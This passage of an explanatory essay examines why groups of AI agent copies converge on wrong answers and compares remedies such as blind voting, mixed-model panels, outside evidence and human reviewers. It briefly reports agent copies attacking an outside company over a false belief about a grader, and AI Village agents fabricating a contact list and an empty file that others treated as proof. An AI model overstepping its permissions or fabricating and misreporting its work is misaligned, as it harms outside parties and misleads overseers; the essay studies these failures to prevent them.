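The private-answer test would help separate these explanations. Researchers could give fresh copies the same instructions and the same paper but no message board, then ask whether a grader will read their transcripts. They could also see how many would attack an outside company alone. If most copies expected a grader to read their transcripts, the belief was a shared blind spot. If few attacked alone but most did so with the board, communication made the difference, though not necessarily through pressure.

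Nobody has published such a comparison for the internal model. OpenAI deactivated it after the incident, and Wijk and colleagues could not question it.

Chidichimo (2026), in *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems*, did something similar with agents that had accepted a false claim about a colleague's travel plans. When he asked them again with the whole conversation in view, 58 percent of their answers were still false. When he removed the messages supporting the claim, 2 percent were. Removing messages would probably have helped much less with an agent that had read the ExploitGym paper, because its belief did not depend on anyone's messages.

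## Which remedies work against which failure

Remedies for groupthink help members use what they already know, but correcting a shared blind spot requires bringing in something none of them knows. Most standard advice about group decisions concerns how members talk to one another, so an organization of AI copies could follow all of it and still make every mistake the copies share.

### Janis's recommendations

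The early draft of Janis's essay on groupthink lists nine recommendations, which he drew partly from the Cuban missile crisis and the planning of the Marshall Plan. Several are meant to bring out doubts that members already have. Leaders should not state a preference at the start, should ask every member to act as a critic, and should accept criticism themselves. At least one member should play devil's advocate, arguing against the majority whatever they really think. The group should sometimes split into subgroups under different chairs. After reaching a preliminary agreement, it should hold a "second-chance" meeting where members voice any remaining doubts.

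Janis's other recommendations could also bring in new knowledge. He advised members to discuss the question with trusted colleagues elsewhere in the organization and report the colleagues' reactions. He also recommended inviting outside experts to meetings to challenge the core members, and having several separate groups work on the same question under different leaders. If a rival is involved, he wanted the group to spend a whole session on the rival's warning signals and possible intentions. Janis acknowledged that his methods could prolong debate in a crisis, cause anger or lead to leaks.

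The advice about leaders has the most experimental support, since directive leaders narrowed discussion more consistently than any other condition Janis proposed. Parallel groups are less useful when they consist of copies. Three teams of copies given the same documents will probably give the same wrong answer to a question in their shared blind spot, and a manager may mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. For copies, outside expertise has to come from a person, a different model or a source of facts they lack.

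### Secret votes and simultaneous votes

A secret vote hides who voted for what, so members have less reason to vote to please their colleagues. This should help with AI models too, since most of the models Bito and colleagues tested conformed more when others would see their votes. But a secret vote after a discussion can't undo informational influence, because members have already heard what the others think.

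In a simultaneous vote, members answer before seeing anyone else's answer, which also prevents cascades like the one among the farmers. Reid and colleagues recommend a version for AI agents called blind voting, in which the system hides the other agents' answers until each agent has given its first response. They also suggest varying the order in which agents contribute, so that the same agent does not always set the starting point.

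Skipping the discussion may make little difference to accuracy. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) tested 23 small open models on four sets of questions with definite answers. One copy working alone was right 80.4 percent of the time on average, compared with 84.4 percent for three copies that debated for three rounds and 84.8 percent for a majority vote among nine separate answers. Debate and voting both produced nine answers per question, but debate required the models to process 3.4 times as much text.

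Voting works less well when copies have different documents, because each copy may lack the fact that would change its answer. In that case the copies should exchange facts, but not opinions, before they vote.

### Assigned and sincere dissent

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, doubted that a devil's advocate could replace a real dissenter. She describes her first test of this, begun in 1998, in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Participants in groups of four discussed a personal injury case by computer, and all of them favored low compensation. In some groups, messages from another member argued for a high award. Participants believed that this member was either sincere or playing devil's advocate at the experimenter's request. The researchers had written all the messages beforehand, so the arguments were the same in both cases.

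People who faced a sincere dissenter later listed thoughts on both sides of the case, while those who faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts in favor of their original position. The devil's advocate seems to have made them surer of it.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one the group knew agreed with the assigned argument, one it knew disagreed, and one whose opinion it didn't know. Participants produced more and better solutions to a management problem with the sincere dissenter than with any of the advocates, even the one who openly believed the argument and followed the same script as the dissenter. Nemeth suspects that people engage less with someone who is playing a part because they can't change that person's mind.

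These experiments measured thoughts and ideas, not whether groups chose correctly. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) came closer to real decisions in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, which studied 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already favor, and real disagreement among members reduced this bias more than devil's advocacy did. In a hidden-profile experiment, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues found that groups hardly ever chose the best option when all members initially preferred the same inferior one. Groups whose members disagreed did better even when no member started with the right answer, mainly because they discussed the options more intensively.

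Assigning a critic has a further limit when all the members are copies, because telling a copy to criticize a plan gives it a reason to look for problems but no new knowledge. Suppose the five accountants who learned from the outdated manual ask one of them to criticize a tax return. She might find an arithmetic error or a missing receipt, but she has no reason to question the rule that all five learned. When her objections fail, the others may trust the return more. A copy told to argue for the opposite answer to a yes-or-no question could still happen to be right, but the other copies would judge its argument using the false belief they all share.

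Copies can sincerely disagree when their answers differ by chance. In the earlier example of nine members with one blind spot, at least one member is right on 61 percent of the blind-spot questions. A company could first collect answers privately, then ask any copy that disagreed to explain why, instead of choosing a critic at random.

### Stubborn models reject good advice too

Many proposed remedies tell a model to trust its own judgment. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, measured the downside of this in 23 open models. Each model answered a question alone, then answered again after reading that its peers had unanimously given a different answer. The study recorded resistance, which is how often a model kept a correct answer when its peers were wrong, and receptivity, which is how often it dropped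 a wrong answer when its peers were right.

The researchers tested six methods. In one, a devil's advocate gave a second wrong answer. In question distillation, they condensed the exchange so that the majority's answer stood out less. They also gave the model an "empowered persona" that encouraged independence. For reflection, they asked the model to reconsider, and for anchored reconsideration, they told it to change its answer only if it could name a reason. In the sixth method, they asked the model to reason step by step before answering. The table shows the change each method made on a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions.

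| Method | Change in resistance (points) | Change in receptivity (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocate | +1.5 | −3.7 |
| Question distillation | +5.1 | −5.8 |
| Empowered persona | +4.5 | −9.5 |
| Reflection | +7.9 | −15.3 |
| Anchored reconsideration | +4.9 | −10.7 |
| Reasoning first | +2.6 | +2.2 |

The five methods that required an immediate answer and the models' normal behavior all fell close to one line. Any method that made models resist wrong peers more also made them reject more correct ones. The same pattern held for hard science questions and obscure facts, and on those questions reasoning also fell on or near the line. Hussain and Nielbo had designed anchored reconsideration to avoid this trade-off, but it didn't. A model that has only its own answer and its peers' answer can favor one or the other, but it can't learn from an instruction which is right.

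Reflection lowered receptivity by almost two points for every point it added to resistance. It therefore helps only if a model is right and its peers wrong about twice as often as the reverse. But a copy that disagrees with its peers will often be the one that is wrong. In the nine-member example, one member disagrees with the other eight on 31 percent of all questions, and that member is wrong seven times out of eight. Making every copy less willing to change its answer would save some correct answers on blind-spot questions but preserve far more random errors.

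The devil's advocate increased resistance so little that the gain could be due to chance. Nemeth, in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, argues that even a mistaken challenge to a unanimous majority frees people to disagree. Models seem to need a dissenter who is right. One correct dissenter reduced conformity from 22.8 to 15.3 percent on the exam questions, but a correct ally hardly helped the models in Soffer and colleagues' experiment. People may be similar, since Hussain and Nielbo cite a 1969 experiment in which a dissenter with a more extreme answer reduced conformity only on some kinds of question.

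Reasoning did better because it can give a model evidence that does not come from its peers. In subjects such as mathematics and physics, where a model can work out the answer, reasoning raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. In subjects that depend on remembering facts, it changed neither significantly. Hussain and Nielbo divided the subjects after seeing a similar pattern across their three sets of questions, but an independent rater who knew only the rule for dividing them classified 56 of the 57 subjects the same way.

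An agent should therefore work through a problem before it sees what the others think, if the problem allows that. Hussain and Nielbo expect that looking up a source or using a tool would help even where reasoning does not, but they did not test this. Reasoning also doesn't make copies' opinions independent, because the same weights produce every copy's reasoning. Althoubi found that reasoning can reduce the number of errors while making the remaining ones more alike.

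### Replacing four of the nine members

Adding different models can help with a shared blind spot, but a majority vote may lose most of the benefit. In the nine-member example, a tenth of the questions fall in the blind spot. Each member gets 90 percent of those wrong and 5 percent of the others. A company could replace four members with models that each err independently on 20 percent of all questions.

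The vote is still wrong on about 80 percent of blind-spot questions. All five remaining copies err on 59 percent of them, and five votes are a majority. When four copies err, the vote is wrong if even one new model makes the same mistake. The new models are also less accurate on ordinary questions. Overall, the panel's error rate falls only from 10.0 to 8.1 percent.

But the share of blind-spot questions on which all nine members give the same wrong answer falls from 39 percent to about 0.1 percent. When the panel is wrong, its members now nearly always disagree, which helps only if disagreement triggers a check. The next table shows the results if the check always finds the right answer.

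| Panel | When someone checks | Questions checked | Answers still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine copies | Never | 0% | 10.0% |
| Nine copies | Three or more members disagree with the majority | 1.3% | 9.5% |
| Nine copies | Any member disagrees | 39% | 3.9% |
| Five copies, four other models | Never | 0% | 8.1% |
| Five copies, four other models | Three or more members disagree with the majority | 15% | 1.2% |
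| Five copies, four other models | Any member disagrees | 71% | 0.01% |

Checking close votes removes almost none of the errors with nine copies, because the copies rarely split on a blind-spot question. With the mixed panel, the same rule removes about 85 percent of the errors and requires checking 15 percent of the questions.

The four new models must also err independently of one another. If they were copies of one model and always erred together, all nine members would give the same wrong answer to 12 percent of the blind-spot questions. A plain vote would then be wrong on 10.8 percent of all questions, slightly more than with the original nine. Real models from other families also share some of the copies' mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models across families barely reduced the false claims that both accepted.

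### Different roles or different models

Role prompts are an easier way to vary a team, because a company can tell one copy to act as a skeptic and another as an engineer. Ferreira and colleagues tried this with personas such as a "meticulous analyst" and a Zen master who speaks in riddles, though the teams they report all used the stranger ones. For each model, they assembled teams that ranged from three nearly identical personas to the three that differed most in the model's internal representations.

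Every kind of team with personas did worse than a debate without them. Nearly identical personas lowered scores by 4.2 to 7.3 percentage points on the three sets of questions that left room for improvement. More varied personas recovered some of the loss, but they did not make agents disagree more in their first answers. The loss was smaller for stronger models, and with the largest model, teams with the most varied personas beat a vote among separate answers on two sets of questions. Personas based on useful job descriptions might also do better than personas such as a Zen master.

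Roles seem more promising when they assign different checks. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) compared running 12 prompts, each directed at a different aspect of a proof, with running the best single prompt 12 times. The varied prompts produced more accurate judgments of the proofs, but combining them into one long prompt lost most of the benefit. Nitarach's varied instructions for solving olympiad problems, however, brought no gain. A prompt can get a copy to check a step it would otherwise skip, but it can't correct a false belief the copy has about that step.

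Medical diagnosis may be another good use of roles. In *Social Chain of Thought*, Coburn, Sanner and Silver (2026) had one model play five specialists who proposed diagnoses, challenged one another and voted on a ranked list. With every model except the smallest, the group's list included 4 to 12 percentage points more of the correct diagnoses than a single agent's list. This measure favors a broad list, which isn't possible when a vote has to settle on one answer. Coburn and colleagues acknowledge that specialists who share a model still share its biases.

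Ferreira and colleagues write that earlier research, including a 2025 paper by Hangfan Zhang and colleagues, had reported the most consistent benefits from mixing different models. Their own results are less favorable to mixed debates. Mixed teams reversed 63.7 percent of wrong initial majorities, compared with 42.9 percent for single-model teams. But across 80 mixed teams of three, debate was right 88.4 percent of the time, compared with 89.4 percent for a vote among the same models' separate answers. Most of the benefit of using different models was therefore available without any discussion.

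Weak members can easily cancel this benefit. In debate, teams of three strong models scored 93.7 percent, teams of three middling models 87.0 percent, and teams of three weak models 75.6 percent. When a team combined strong and weak models in a two-to-one ratio, its vote was right 85.7 percent of the time, compared with 81.4 percent when the ratio was reversed. In *The Cost of Consensus*, mixed teams did worse than teams made up of copies of their best member in six of eight comparisons. A company should therefore look for models that are about as good as its own but fail on different questions.

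Mixing models does not stop them from conforming either. Models in the mixed teams in *The Cost of Consensus* deferred to their peers about as often as models in teams of copies did. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) gave creative tasks to teams of five models from different families. Debate produced better ideas than voting did, but a narrower range of them.

Training copies on different data could give them knowledge that a prompt can't. A company might train some copies further on cases the model usually gets wrong, although they would then no longer be exact copies. Ferreira and colleagues list further training, different tools and different information as possible sources of variety that their experiments did not test. Further training on a narrow task may leave the original blind spot in place, as in Reid and colleagues' hypothetical bank, where five specialized agents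 missed the same fraud.

### Evidence from outside the group

Even a mixed team can share a false belief if its members rely on the same bad source. Reid and colleagues describe a case from mid-2025 in AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies work together. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts for an event. When it asked Claude Sonnet to find the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name. Other agents treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

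Reid and colleagues recommend recording who created each shared file and on what evidence, so that agents can tell a verified record from something another agent made up. They also recommend periodically checking important facts and terms against an outside source. These checks help with both failures, but only if the source is right. The agents that attacked Hugging Face consulted the ExploitGym paper about the grader, and it misled them.

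Testing a shared belief directly is often better than getting another opinion on it. Copies that all believe a program works can run it, and copies that agree on a forecast can wait for the result. The agents in the Hugging Face incident gave up false theories about computer resets, which they could test, but kept their belief about the grader, which they couldn't test. Copies that write their own tests may all miss the same case, so some tests should come from outside the group.

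Human reviewers and models have different gaps in their knowledge, but people can't read everything that hundreds of copies produce. Reviewers who keep approving mostly good work begin to trust it automatically, and tired reviewers stop looking closely. Reid and colleagues suggest limiting each reviewer's workload, sending people only risky or unusual decisions, and planting known errors in the work to measure how many reviewers catch. They also suggest leaving some decisions entirely to people, so that reviewers keep the skills they need.

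Reviewers should also record their own answers to a sample of questions before they see what the copies concluded. Otherwise a unanimous recommendation may sway them as it sways another copy. The sample should include questions on which every copy agreed, because if only disagreements go to people, nobody will see the unanimous mistakes.

### The Gradient Institute's controls

Reid and colleagues recommend different controls for shared blind spots (the structural path to false consensus) and conformity (the dynamic path).

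| Path | Recommended controls |
|---|---|
| Structural | Find out which agents share a base model, training data or prompts. Use different models and prompts, especially for an agent that evaluates the others. |
| Dynamic | Use blind voting and vary the order of contributions. Shorten or summarize the history of the discussion. Add a devil's advocate, distill the context, or ask agents to reflect. |

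The evidence for these controls is uneven. Blind voting directly removes the influence it targets. But Hussain and Nielbo found that methods including the devil's advocate, distillation and reflection made models reject correct peers as well as wrong ones. Shortening the history could also remove an agent's own earlier answer, and three of the four models Ni and Zou tested gave in more often when that answer was hidden. For the structural path, the case for using different models is stronger than the case for using different prompts.

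In the institute's 2025 report, Reid and colleagues suggest measuring how varied agents' answers are before relying on their agreement. They warn that agents can express the same idea in different words, which makes them look more diverse than they are. Comparing the agents' errors on questions with known answers avoids this problem.

The last table shows which of the main remedies work against each of the three processes that can lead a group to agree on a wrong answer. "Following others" covers cascades and other informational influence.

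| Remedy | Groupthink | Following others for good reasons | Shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader withholds an opinion | Helps | Helps if members would treat the opinion as evidence | No effect |
| Secret vote after discussion | Helps | Little effect | No effect |
| Simultaneous vote before discussion | Helps | Helps, unless members hold different facts | No effect |
| Assigned devil's advocate | Weaker than sincere dissent | Unreliable in models | Helps only if a member can think of the objection |
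| Instructions to resist peers | Reduce conformity, but also block correct advice | Same trade-off | No effect |
| Reasoning before seeing other answers | Helps if members can work out the answer | Helps if members can work out the answer | Can reduce errors, but copies share those that remain |
| More copies, or parallel groups of copies | Parallel groups may help | Helps if they answer separately | No effect |
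| Different models of similar accuracy | Little effect alone | Little effect alone | Helps, especially if disagreement triggers a check |
| Outside evidence and real-world tests | Helps if the group must respond to the result | Helps | Helps most |
| Human reviewers who answer first | Helps | Helps | Helps if they know what the copies don't |
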